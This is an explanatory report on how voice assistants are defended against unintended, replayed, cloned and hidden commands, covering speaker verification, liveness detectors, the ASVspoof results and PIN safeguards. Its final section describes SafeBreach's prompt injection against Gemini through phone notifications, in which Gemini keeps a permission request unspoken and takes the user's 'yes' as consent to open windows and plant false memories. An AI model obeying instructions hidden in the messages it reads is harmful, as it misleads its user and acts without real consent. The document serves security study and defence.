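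A detector trained on known attacks may not catch new ones. Carlini and colleagues trained a detector, separate from the recogniser, on normal speech and on commands they had made without knowledge of how the recogniser worked. It caught 99.8% of those commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones, or about one request every 25 days in a household that makes 20 a day. It caught only about 70% of 51 commands that were made with full knowledge of the Sphinx recogniser and were not in the detector's training data.

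Ning and colleagues' microphone cover distorts sound before it enters the device. One of its channels amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, which upsets the balance a hidden command depends on but leaves ordinary speech understandable. The cover's fixed design is a weakness here too, because an attacker could buy one, measure the distortion and try to compensate for it.

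## Checking whose voice it is

Most of the defences so far look for something suspicious in a sound, such as traces of ultrasound or a match with a known commercial. Speaker verification instead checks whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person. It can reject a stranger at the window, or a television presenter whose broadcast has not been fingerprinted. It does much less against a copy of the owner's voice, which is far easier to make now than when manufacturers designed the first voice checks.

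### From a voice to a score

Products often combine speaker verification and speaker identification, which *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) treats separately. Verification tests a claim that the speaker is a particular person. Identification picks the speaker out of a known group, or finds that nobody in it matches. A phone with one owner needs only verification, but a kitchen speaker has to identify who is asking before it can read out the right calendar.

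Both tasks compare a new voice with lists of numbers computed from samples the user gave at enrolment, as Apple's "Hey Siri" feature did. The numbers should depend on the speaker and as little as possible on the words or the room. In the version Apple described in 2018, the software divided the spoken phrase "Hey Siri" into 17 successive pieces and described the sound of each with 26 numbers, 442 in all. These still reflected the room and the pronunciation as well as the speaker, so a neural network condensed them into 100 numbers that mostly reflected the speaker.

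Apple trained that network to identify which of 16,000 users was speaking, using about 150 recordings from each. It then removed the final layer, which picked out the user, and kept the 100 numbers that fed into it. Since those numbers can separate 16,000 known people, they should also separate people whose voices were not in the training data.

The phone then measures how closely two lists match. If a is the list from an enrolled sample and b the list from a new one,

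similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. For example, with lists of two numbers, an enrolled sample (3, 4) and a new sample (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A new sample of (4, −3) would score 0. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the score. The phone then compares the average of these scores with its threshold.

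When a household enrols several people, a stranger is more likely to sound like one of them. Google allows up to six people per home. Apple measured a 3.2% chance that a stranger would pass as a single owner. If that chance applied independently to each of six people, a stranger would pass as at least one of them about 18% of the time.

### What the makers use voice profiles for

Google and Amazon present their voice profiles mainly as a way to personalise answers, but Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* also mentions limiting who can place orders.

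| Feature | Stated purpose | How it starts | Where the profile is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's personalised "Hey Siri" (2018) | Fewer unwanted activations | The owner speaks five phrases during setup, or skips this step | On the phone |
| Google's Voice Match | Personal results, hands-free use, better recognition in noise | Google prompts the user when a feature needs it | In the Google account and on the user's devices |
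| Amazon's voice ID | Personalised responses, and optional limits on purchases | The user creates it | On Amazon's servers |

The check therefore gives no protection until someone enrols. According to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*, anyone can get personal results from a speaker if the person who set it up allowed such results and nobody has turned on Voice Match. Amazon warns that anyone who uses a customer's devices may be able to access the notes that the customer asks Alexa+ to remember. However, VentureBeat reported that Alexa would begin automatically recognising users when they said "Alexa, play music", unless they switched this off, but would use the result only to choose songs.

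Amazon enables voice purchasing by default, and customers have to choose the setting that limits it to recognised members of the household. The limit does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. With this setting on, the man in the British cat food advertisement would have had to sound like somebody in the viewer's home. But VentureBeat reported that customers with a voice profile could buy things without entering their four-digit code. Those purchases relied on a voice, which any visitor can hear and record, instead of a secret code.

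Google's "Unlock with Voice Match" feature once let Android owners fully unlock their phones by speaking to Google Assistant. Google warned users beforehand that "a similar voice or recording of your voice" could also unlock the phone, 9to5Google reported. Google left the feature out of its Pixel 3 phones and began removing it from others in 2019, before cloned voices were widely available. Engadget's *‘OK Google’ will no longer fully unlock your phone* (2019) explains that owners would then have to unlock the phone another way to go beyond the Assistant's own screen.

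GearBrain quotes a warning from Google that someone who sounds like the owner might be able to send an email, make a payment or view the calendar through Voice Match.

### Television presenters and strangers

Voice checks work best against people who have no connection with the owner. At the rate Apple measured, a presenter who said "Hey Siri" within earshot of a million enrolled iPhones would wake about 32,000 of them. By Amazon's best-case estimate, 100,000 to 200,000 of a million Echos would still respond to an unexpected broadcast when audio fingerprints are used to stop it. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests on different devices. Each phone can also run the voice check alone, without waiting for other homes to report the same sound.

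Voice matching helps less on a smart speaker, which treats an unrecognised voice as a guest's, so a television character can still set an alarm.

A stranger, such as a neighbour, who passes the voice check because they sound like the owner will probably pass it again. Relatives are the people most likely to sound like the owner, and they are also more likely than strangers to be in the house.

Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case in their 2017 study of ultrasonic commands, in which a thief has never heard the phone's owner. They enrolled one of Google's synthetic voices as the owner of an iPhone 4s, then played the phone "Hey Siri" in 89 other synthetic voices from nine suppliers. Siri woke for 35 of them, or 39%. The results varied by supplier, from seven of one company's 12 voices to one of another's 13.

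The researchers also played a command to call a number in each of the 89 voices. Siri accepted the command in all of them, because it compared the voice with the owner's only for the wake phrase.

The 39% is about 12 times the rate Apple published for real people, but it does not mean that two in five strangers could wake a typical iPhone. The phone was an old model, and its software may have been older than the software Apple tested in 2018. In Apple's tests, the simpler method that the neural network replaced accepted 11.9% of other people's attempts. The researchers also enrolled only one voice, which may have been easy to match, and synthetic voices may resemble one another more than human voices do.

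The test does show that a thief might not need to know anything about the owner's voice, since they can try several voices on a stolen phone and need only one to work. The unchecked command was a clearer weakness. The system Apple described for iOS 17 addresses it by also testing the voice on the whole request.

### Copies of the owner's voice

Checking the voice throughout the whole request stops somebody who has only a recording of the owner saying "Hey Siri", but it does not stop a cloned voice, which can be built from a fairly small amount of the owner's speech and can speak the entire request. According to King, synthetic speech improved steadily for decades, then improved sharply and became natural enough to deceive listeners. King's assessment is that verification systems can be highly vulnerable to such speech and need a separate check for it.

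In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a modern verification model with copies of 50 Mandarin speakers' voices. They made the copies with two text-to-speech systems, which read out written text, and one voice converter, which changes one speaker's voice into another's. They set the model's threshold so that it would accept the wrong human speaker only once in 10,000 attempts (0.01%), much stricter than Apple's 3.2%.

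| Speech played to the model | Accepted as the real person | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| First text-to-speech system | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Second text-to-speech system | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice converter | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| Genuine speech from the same person | No figure | Typically 0.6 to 0.8 |

The model accepted the copies thousands of times as often as it was set to accept other people. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because the check measures resemblance to the owner and cloning software produces that resemblance. If the scores spread evenly around their average, a threshold of 0.68 would still let through about half of the copies from the first text-to-speech system, and it would also reject some genuine speech.

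Hong and colleagues tested a verification model that they designed for research and trained themselves, although they describe the systems they defeated as commercial, so their percentages do not apply directly to Siri, Alexa or any bank. They don't report how often the model rejected genuine speakers, so readers can't tell how usable it was at that setting. They also used 20 minutes of clear speech from each person, which is easy to find for a podcaster but not for everyone.

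The best-known cases outside the laboratory involve banks. In 2017 the non-identical twin of the BBC reporter Dan Simmons got into Simmons's HSBC account by imitating his voice over the phone. In 2023 the Vice journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to pass the voice check at Lloyds Bank and could then see his balances and recent transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Both were demonstrations with the account holder's consent, so they show that the checks could fail but not how often thieves succeed.

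In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for financial institutions to still accept a voiceprint as authentication, because AI had "fully defeated" it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, replied that they might think about partnering on the problem. "Fully defeated" overstates the measured results, in which the model rejected between 17% and 57% of the copies. This may hardly matter to a bank, since a criminal who fails once can call again unless the bank limits attempts.

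Amazon's cloud business, AWS, set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, which checked callers' voices for company call centres, according to its *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. The evidence that voice cloning prompted the decision is poor. A consultant quoted by Biometric Update blamed insufficient investment and a lack of expertise at Amazon, and Amazon recommended that customers move to Pindrop, which also offers voice authentication. The service was separate from the voice ID feature on Echo speakers.

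Some banks have moved towards voice checks. In May 2024, Bank of Ireland announced an investment of more than €34 million in its phone and customer systems, including voice checks that it said would improve protection against fraud (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). AIB, another Irish bank, invites callers to say "My Voice is my Password" and compares the voice to a fingerprint, unique to each customer (*What is Voice ID?*), but a unique voice can still be easy to copy.

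A human listener is not a dependable substitute. In written testimony to the US Senate's aging committee in July 2026, Benda (2026) warned that hearing someone's voice no longer proves who they are, since a voice message that sounds like a loved one may not be from them.

None of these cases involves a home assistant. A thief usually has more to gain from a bank account than from a kitchen speaker, and attacking the speaker requires both recordings of the owner and a way to play the copied voice nearby. Former partners, relatives and colleagues are among the people best placed to have both. To guard against them, an assistant needs evidence other than the sound of the voice, such as a code the owner has kept secret, or a reliable way to tell live speech from a loudspeaker.

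### Rejected owners and stored voices

Every voice check rejects some of the people it should accept. At the 5.2% rejection rate that Apple measured for "Hey Siri", an owner who makes 20 requests a day would be rejected about once a day. Having to repeat a request is a small nuisance when setting a timer, but it could be dangerous when calling for help. Amazon lets anyone in a household with its emergency subscription say "Alexa, call for help". If Alexa accepted only enrolled voices, a visitor who found the owner on the floor couldn't use that command.

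An average can also hide large differences between people. If a system rejected 3% of attempts by nine-tenths of its users and 25% of attempts by the rest, its overall rate would still be 5.2%. Apple did not break down its results by accent, age or health, so its figures cannot show whether the system worked much worse for some groups. In the test of its voice comparison, the users' average pitch ranged from 75 to 250 Hz, and many young children speak above that range. Children's voices also change as they grow, so an old profile may stop matching.

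Google asks people who speak several languages to teach Voice Match their voice in each one, which adds work for bilingual families. Apple's stated goal was for its software to recognise an owner who had just woken up or was speaking loudly, but a bad cold or a stroke can change a voice more than that. King notes that researchers have used cloning to give synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, which can take away speech. A check that refused all synthetic speech would lock these people out of their own devices.

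Companies also have to store data about a voice to recognise it. Apple's 2018 system stored on the phone the lists of numbers that made up a user's voice profile. It also kept the "Hey Siri" recordings they came from, so that it could rebuild the profile when a software update improved the network. Google deletes an inactive Voice Match model from a device after 12 months if nothing else on the device uses it, and tells users that voice models may count as biometric data in some places. Amazon deletes the model of a voice that Alexa has not recognised for 18 months.

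A customer cannot change a stolen voice the way they can change a stolen password. The recordings are probably more sensitive than the lists of numbers used to recognize a voice, because cloning software works from speech. If customers choose not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes their voice IDs and the feature stops working, so Alexa can no longer restrict purchases to their own voices.

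## Telling a live speaker from a loudspeaker

A thief with a copy of the owner's voice, however good, has to play it through a loudspeaker for a home assistant to hear it. Television presenters, recordings of the owner and commands hidden in songs also reach the device through loudspeakers. A device that could recognise loudspeakers could therefore ignore most of the unintended speakers described so far, whatever their voices sounded like. It would still obey a neighbour who shouted through the window, and it could not tell a request from a remark to a friend.

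### Traces a loudspeaker leaves in the sound

Cheap loudspeakers sacrifice accuracy for loudness, and the resulting distortion can reveal that a voice is coming from a loudspeaker. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that uses this distortion. In the paper's example, about 70% of the power of a live voice lay below 1 kHz, while a phone's loudspeaker spread the same share across frequencies up to about 4 kHz.

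Their detector, also called Void, measures this by keeping a running total of the power from the lowest frequency to the highest. If four bands hold 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the power, the running totals are 70, 90, 97 and 100, which rise steeply and then flatten. If each band holds 25%, the totals are 25, 50, 75 and 100, which form a straight line. Void scores how closely the totals follow a straight line, with 1 being perfectly straight. The live voice scored 0.80 and the phone 0.97.

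Better loudspeakers do not spread the power in this way, so Void also examines the low frequencies, where a live voice has more sharp peaks than a good loudspeaker produces. Void reduces each command to a total of 97 measurements and passes them to a single classifier.

The researchers recorded 120 volunteers saying about 50 commands each, then replayed the commands through 15 loudspeakers, including phones, a smart television and a home cinema system. Void's equal error rate was 0.3%. It rose to 11.6% on a public dataset that other researchers had recorded with 26 playback devices, some of them professional studio equipment. In a household that makes 20 requests a day, Void would wrongly refuse one request every 17 days at the lower rate and more than two a day at the higher rate.

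Loudspeaker quality explains part of the gap. Void caught at least 98.6% of the replays from each of five loudspeakers in the researchers' own collection, but only 81.1% from one studio loudspeaker in the public dataset.

Void also caught other attacks that depend on loudspeakers, flagging 99.7% of a set of commands distorted until people could not understand them and all 311 ultrasonic commands that an Echo Dot had accepted. To simulate an attacker who knew how Void worked, the researchers used ordinary sound-editing software to restore the low-frequency balance of a live voice. Void still caught between 86% and 89% of the edited samples. They argue that attackers cannot do much better because the loudspeaker adds its own distortion after the editing, but they edited the samples by hand and did not try an automated search for better edits.

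Other researchers have used the fact that people form different speech sounds at different places in the mouth and throat, whereas a loudspeaker produces every sound at the same place. When a person holds a phone close to their face, the delay between a sound reaching one of its two microphones and the other varies slightly from sound to sound. Ahmed and colleagues report that the VoiceLive system reached a 1% equal error rate with 12 participants, but the method needs the person's mouth near the phone, so it would not suit a smart speaker used from across the kitchen.

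### Direction and movement

A smart speaker can use its several microphones to work out where a sound comes from. A sound from straight ahead reaches two microphones 7 cm apart at the same time, while a sound from one side reaches the farther one up to about 0.2 milliseconds later. If this delay keeps changing, the source is probably moving, which makes it more likely to be a person than a television.

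In 2018, Amazon researchers combined this evidence with the spectrum of the sound, using an Echo Dot with seven microphones in a ring. *How Alexa Is Learning to Ignore TV, Radio, and Other Media Players* describes their neural network, in which one branch received the energy of the sound in 64 frequency bands and the other received the differences in arrival time. The researchers trained it on 311 hours of recordings from volunteers. Only 12% of those recordings contained media sound, so they added 67 hours of it from single-microphone recordings, with artificial delays to imitate seven microphones.

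Adding the arrival times improved accuracy by 8% to 37%, depending on the type of sound:

| Sound from a media player | Accuracy with spectrum and arrival times | Accuracy with spectrum only |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture that included singing | 100% | No figure |
| Speech with music or sound effects | 97% | No figure |
| Speech alone | 76% | 68% |
| Music or sound effects alone | 75% | 62% |

The result for speech alone matters most for unwanted commands. A news presenter who says "Alexa" usually has no music behind the words, and the classifier was wrong about speech alone roughly one time in four. Background music helps identify a broadcast but is much less likely than speech to contain a request.

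Movement is also a weak clue over the two or three seconds that a request takes. An owner on the sofa may not move, and somebody can carry a phone playing a recording. In 2019 VentureBeat reported that Amazon's scientists were still refining the classifier, which was separate from the acoustic fingerprints already protecting customers.

Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) reported much better results from a smart speaker's microphones in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*. Their detector distinguished live voices from playback with 99.84% accuracy on 32,780 recordings, which included attacks from 14 playback devices. That accuracy may not hold for other playback devices, given how much Void's error rate rose on another group's recordings.

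### A sensor on the body or a camera

A loudspeaker can reproduce a person's voice but not the vibration of their body as they speak. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (2017) describes a system called VAuth, in which the owner wears an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement, on the chest, neck or face. The assistant compares the vibrations from the sensor with the sound from its own microphone and accepts a command only if they match. Ahmed and colleagues put VAuth's detection rate at about 97%.

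A perfect copy of the owner's voice would not get an attacker past VAuth, because the owner's throat would be still while the copy played. VAuth therefore does not depend on detection methods keeping up with voice cloning. But it assumes that the owner never lends out the wearable, and it leaves theft to other methods. The owner would have to wear the device for every request, and a guest without one could not turn on the lights. VAuth also does not show whom the owner is addressing, since a remark to a friend produces matching vibrations too.

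A camera can help tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker by checking whether somebody in the room is facing the device and moving their lips as the words arrive. Google introduced a related feature called Look and Talk in 2022 for the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. It lets an enrolled owner look at the screen and speak without first saying the wake phrase. A camera check would reject legitimate commands from the next room, and it might accept a television presenter, who also faces the device and moves their lips.

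### The ASVspoof challenges

Most of the public evidence on detecting replayed and synthetic voices comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. The organisers supply labelled recordings for training and test the teams' detectors on new recordings.

The 2015 round of the ASVspoof challenge covered synthetic and converted voices, and the 2017 round covered only replayed recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) calls the 2017 data one of the first standard resources for replay detection. The best 2017 entry had an equal error rate of 6.7% and the worst 45.6%, hardly better than guessing. The 2019 and 2021 rounds included both kinds of attack.

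The newest round, ASVspoof 5, took place in 2024 and had no replay task. It simulated an attacker who posts a fake recording online or feeds one directly into a telephone line, so no sound crosses a room (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). The results are therefore more relevant to banks than to smart speakers. The genuine speech came from nearly 2,000 people reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier rounds used about 100 people in a studio. The organisers tested detectors on 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

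Two detectors that had done well in earlier rounds now had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team using only the supplied training data reached 8.61%. The best team in the open contest, which also allowed large speech models that others had trained on huge collections of recordings, reached 2.59%.

That winning detector would have been useless at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. They assumed that one recording in 20 would be fake and that accepting a fake would cost ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. For scores that measure the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale, this gives

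threshold = −log[(1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05)] = −log 1.9 ≈ −0.64

The winner's scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every fake. Its equal error rate was still excellent because the organisers calculate that figure at the best possible threshold, which they can find only when they already know which recordings are fake. Converting each original score y to log(y ÷ (1 − y)) is an easy fix. It turns a score of 0.2 into about −1.39, which falls below the threshold. A manufacturer has to make such adjustments before release, without knowing what sounds customers' homes will contain.

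*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a fuller evaluation of the same round, also tested the detectors on unfamiliar recordings. Four of the five leading teams in the open contest ran their detectors on data from earlier rounds and on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. All but one of the error rates rose above 10%. The increase was large even on the 2019 data, whose synthetic voices predated the competition by five years. In the main contest, the hardest attack to detect for teams limited to the supplied data was a system that joins pieces of recorded speech together, a method that predates neural networks.

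### Replays of real and cloned voices

In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) again included loudspeakers in the test. They collected genuine and cloned speech, then replayed half of each through a laptop or tablet and recorded it on a phone. They trained three detectors on the resulting data. The harder part of the test used different loudspeakers and microphones, a larger room and five voice generators that were not in the training data.

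The table sets their results beside comparable tests of Void and the ASVspoof 5 detectors. It gives equal error rates.

| Detectors | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Void, trained on men's voices and one loudspeaker | 0.04% (other men, same loudspeaker) | 4.8% (women, two other loudspeakers) |
| Four leading ASVspoof 5 detectors | 3.3% to 4.3% | 6.9% to 26.6% (older rounds and internet clips) |
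| Three detectors trained on EchoFake | 0.3% to 4.0% | 11.9% to 21.1% (new equipment, room and voice generators) |

The EchoFake detectors made most of their errors on replayed recordings of real people. In unfamiliar conditions, the best detector caught 99.7% of cloned speech supplied directly as a file and 97.1% of cloned speech played through a loudspeaker, but only 67.6% of replayed genuine speech. A recording of the owner contains no trace of a voice generator, so a detector can rely only on the effects of the loudspeaker and the room. Making such a recording takes no more skill than recording audio on a phone.

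Detectors trained only on the synthetic speech of the 2019 challenge did far worse, with equal error rates of 43% to 46% on the EchoFake test, where random guessing would give 50%. Training on replays helped, so a manufacturer could improve its detector by collecting recordings from many more loudspeakers and rooms, but it would have to keep doing so as people bought new loudspeakers.

### Whether the speech is meant for the device

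A live person may mention Alexa without addressing it. Wang and colleagues at Amazon built a wake-word verification model to detect such mentions from the sound around the wake word. They cut out the word itself so that the model would work with wake words it hadn't been trained on, for instance if customers could choose their own.

Removing the wake word was not quite enough. The device only estimates where the word begins and ends, so a fragment may remain, and people may use different words around "Alexa" than around "Echo". A model could learn these differences in training and then do badly with a new wake word. The researchers therefore gave it two tasks with opposite aims and trained it to minimise

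Σ [error in judging whether the request was genuine − λ × error in guessing the wake word]

Here λ sets the weight of the second task. Because of the minus sign, the main part of the network improves its total by making the second task harder, so it learns to discard information about the wake word. A separate part of the network is trained at the same time to predict the word, so the main part cannot succeed merely because the predictor is poor.

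The model compared better with models trained on a specific wake word when the researchers left out requests made to the device with the wrong word. The remaining false activations came from broadcasts and from speech addressed to somebody else. The researchers did not measure it, but in examples the model also seemed better at rejecting speech that contained the wake word and was addressed to someone else. They suspected that ordinary models rely too much on the word. Their model has only the surrounding speech to judge by, and somebody telling a story about Alexa has usually been talking before the word comes up.

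The problem is harder when a person does not have to say the wake word. In Alexa's Follow Up Mode, a customer can ask about the weather and then add "How about tomorrow?" Amazon's *How Alexa knows when you're talking to her* describes a model that processes each remark together with the one before it, because "and for tomorrow?" makes sense only after a question about today. Fragments of overheard conversation, such as "weather talking about hal", rarely fit the previous request or form a sentence. The model also uses the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription, since remarks like "thank you" and "stop" could be meant for anybody.

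The equal error rate was 9.1%, compared with 10.6% for the best earlier system, which used only the sound. At 9.1%, the device would act on about one in 11 irrelevant remarks made while it was listening for a follow-up, and ignore the same share of real follow-ups. A version that used the words but ignored their order had an error rate of 19.2%.

Amazon and Google have since made it easier to speak to their assistants without the wake word, but there are few public figures for how often Alexa+ and Gemini for Home respond to a television or a bystander. The 9.1% gives an idea of how hard the task is, but it does not measure how well the 2026 products do it. A language model that can follow the whole conversation may do considerably better.

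A bystander can also interfere by talking over the owner. VentureBeat's *Amazon's AI system could cut Alexa speech recognition errors by 15%* describes a 2019 technique, which Amazon calls anchored speech recognition, that teaches Alexa to ignore speech not intended for it. Alexa uses the voice that said the wake word as a reference and gives less weight to voices that differ from it. This helps when a television is talking over the owner, but if the television said "Alexa", the device would use the television's voice as the reference.

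### Why few of these checks are known to have reached products

Manufacturers do not publish everything they install, so some devices may have undisclosed liveness detection. Amazon tells customers that its servers check for the wake word a second time. Amazon counts "Alexa" spoken on the radio or television as a "false wake", but the second check does not help in that case because someone really did say the word.

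Many of the most accurate detectors are too slow for voice assistants. Engineers at a large company with its own voice assistant told Ahmed and colleagues that they would not normally consider a check that added 100 milliseconds or more. One graphics processor might also have to handle 100 or more commands at once. One model from the winning 2017 ASVspoof entry took 270 milliseconds and 304 megabytes of memory per command on a powerful server. The leading ASVspoof 5 entries mostly combined several detectors, and one combined a dozen.

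Speed cannot be the whole explanation, since Void ran in 35 milliseconds and used 2 megabytes of memory. The engineers also wanted an equal error rate of around 10% or lower. Void narrowly missed this target on the public dataset, but combining it with measurements that speech recognisers already make brought the rate to 8.7%.

Even a 10% rejection rate would be frustrating, as a household that makes 20 requests a day would have two of them refused. Ahmed and colleagues point out that about 90% of people who use assistants on their phones give fewer than 20 commands a month, so at a 5% rate most of them would have less than one command a month rejected. They also suggest that the assistant could ask for a spoken password instead of refusing. A good filter would be more useful on smart speakers, because they sit near televisions for hours, but their owners also make more requests and would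 notice more rejections.

Extra hardware has other drawbacks. Wearables need charging, people who accepted only a microphone object to cameras in their kitchens, and any sensor that stays on uses power. Void and Amazon's television classifier avoid these drawbacks because they use the device's existing microphones.

Even a perfect liveness detector would refuse some legitimate requests, because some of them come from loudspeakers. An owner might call home and ask somebody to hold the phone near the voice assistant, or speak to it through an intercom. Some people who cannot speak type their words into a device that says them aloud. The detector would refuse all their requests, although they may depend on voice control more than anyone else in the house. The manufacturer could let them enrol their synthetic voice as an exception, but anybody who obtained the same voice or a recording of it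 could then use the exception too.

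## Limiting what a spoken command can do

Audio fingerprints, voice checks and liveness detectors all let some unwanted commands through. Manufacturers therefore also add restrictions after the assistant has recognized a command but before it acts. If Alexa requires a spoken PIN to unlock a door, the rule applies equally to a burglar, a television and a cloned voice, so Alexa does not have to tell them apart.

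### What assistants require before they act

The basic safeguard for purchases is requiring a spoken "yes," which the dollhouse broadcast could not easily supply. Owners can also require a four-digit code (Amazon, *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*) or block voice purchases altogether (Amazon, *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*).

Amazon's limit to recognised voices does not cover Kindle books, Prime videos, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay transactions. Tom's Guide published advice from a parent whose children had bought an "extreme fart extension" for Alexa, and recommended turning off voice purchasing completely. If the extension counted as a skill, the limit would not have stopped the children.

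Alexa has stricter rules for locks. It cannot unlock a device until the owner enables this in the app, according to Amazon's developer instructions, updated in September 2026. Consumer Reports says the owner has to re-enter the Amazon password, choose a PIN and then say the PIN each time they unlock the device. After three wrong PINs, Alexa turns the feature off. Amazon's *Alexa, Arm My Security System* (2018) describes similar rules for disarming an alarm. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a PIN or a one-time password.

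Google lets device makers require a "yes" or a PIN before a command runs. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires a PIN to unlock locks, open doors, garages, gates and windows, disarm alarms, switch cameras on or off, and change a router's settings. Google accepts a "yes" for locking a door but says a "yes" check is "not recommended" for security devices.

Siri needs more than a spoken command to unlock a door. Apple's *Control your home with Siri* tells owners to unlock their device before asking. On a HomePod speaker, the owner has to confirm with a face, fingerprint or passcode on an iPhone or iPad, according to iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*. The alarm company SimpliSafe does not let voice commands unlock its smart lock, for security reasons, according to its *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant*.

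A locked phone also limits what an assistant will do. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* says that Gemini, Google's current assistant, can set alarms and control most smart devices on a locked phone, but asks the owner to unlock it before reading out a calendar. In 2017, ultrasonic commands made phones dial numbers. Gemini needs separate permission to make calls or send texts from a locked phone, and this was off by default when Google introduced the setting, Android Authority reported. However, people who had already allowed an assistant on their lock screen automatically got Gemini's other new abilities there, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini update makes the AI much more useful*.

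The table shows which protections apply before the owner changes any settings.

| Action | Protection | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through Alexa | Spoken "yes" | On |
| Buying through Alexa | Four-digit code | Off |
| Buying through Alexa | Recognised voices only | Off |
| Unlocking a door through Alexa | Alexa refuses until the owner enables it, then asks for a PIN | On |
| Unlocking a door through Google's assistant | PIN | On, as a condition of certification |
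| Unlocking a door through Siri | Unlocked phone | On |
| Calling or texting through Gemini on a locked phone | Gemini refuses until the owner allows it | On |
| Any spoken request | Microphone switched off | Off |

Amazon allows voice purchases by default but not voice unlocking. This makes sense for physical goods, because customers can return an unwanted order but cannot undo a burglary. Amazon told Snopes that returns of voice orders were free.

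Switching off the microphone blocks commands from every unintended source, including ultrasound, but also from the owner. Of the 18 Echo owners surveyed for *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022), twelve never turned the microphone off, four rarely did and two sometimes did.

### Secrets and second channels

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the owner chose it at random and Alexa allows three attempts, a guesser has a 0.03% chance of opening the door, even with a perfect copy of the owner's voice. A predictable PIN such as 1234 gives much less protection.

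Other people can overhear a spoken PIN. A recording of the owner unlocking the door contains both the voice and the code, so anyone who plays it back passes both checks. The owner can change the PIN afterwards. A one-time password protects better against recordings, because a used code no longer works. Apple's method protects better still, because it requires a face or a passcode, which sound can't supply.

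A spoken "yes" offers much less protection because it contains no secret. It stops most accidental orders, but somebody who prepares a recording can include the "yes".

### An Echo that obeyed itself

Esposito and colleagues played synthetic voice commands through a third-generation Echo Dot's own loudspeaker. The device's microphone picked them up, and Alexa obeyed. They sent the audio over Bluetooth, which requires someone to have been near the device at least once, and also described a remote version using an internet radio station. When Alexa asked for confirmation, they played a recorded "yes".

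| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buying an item on Amazon | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

In one of the researchers' five purchases, Alexa misheard the product name and ordered a different item. The buyer would have received an email and could have cancelled the order.

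These results depended on a second flaw, which kept the Echo's volume up. An Echo normally turns down whatever it is playing when it hears its wake word, which made long commands hard to recognise. At the reduced volume, none of the attempts to dial a phone number succeeded. Turning down the sound therefore gave some protection, although Amazon probably did it so that the device could hear its owner.

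The only smart-home devices the researchers tested the attack on were lights. Their paper mentions unlocking a front door, but they did not show that the recording could get past a PIN. They did show how an attacker might obtain one, using a skill that impersonated Alexa. In three households, it captured all 41 commands people gave while it was running. Everyone noticed the slow replies, but only one person switched the device off. A skill like this could ask for the PIN, and someone who believed they were talking to Alexa might say it.

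In the household tests, everyone in the same room heard the attack's commands, but nobody more than one room away did. An attacker would therefore do best when the owner was out or asleep. The call light gave little warning, since only 27% of the people surveyed knew that green meant a call was in progress. A security specialist quoted by Threatpost thought that victims of domestic violence were most at risk, which fits with the attacker having to get near the device.

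Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021. Amazon rated them medium severity and was still working on fixes that November. In March 2022 it told Threatpost, "We fixed the remote self-wake issue with Alexa Skills", and said that it monitored skills for malicious behaviour. Stuff reported that Amazon had also patched the radio version.

Amazon's statement did not mention Bluetooth, so it is unclear whether a paired phone could still do this. The researchers suggested that an Echo check its own playback for the wake word and ignore any it finds. Amazon says it still cannot reliably stop an advertisement playing on an Echo from waking the device.

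### Agreeing to a question that Gemini did not read aloud

In the Echo experiment, the owner did not have to say anything. In tests on Gemini, the owner said "yes" and unknowingly authorised an action.

Gemini can read out an Android phone's notifications, so text from anyone who can message the owner may reach the language model. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the security company used such messages for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only meant to read. Google had already blocked a simple version that told Gemini to act the next time the user said "yes", and it failed every time SafeBreach tried it.

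SafeBreach concluded from its tests that Google's software probably checked whether "yes" made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output. The researchers got Gemini to ask the user a harmless question aloud while including a request for permission in its output that it did not read aloud. When the user answered the question they had heard, Gemini treated the answer as consent to the unspoken request. In demonstrations, the researchers used this method to open smart windows, save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily reading of the user's messages.

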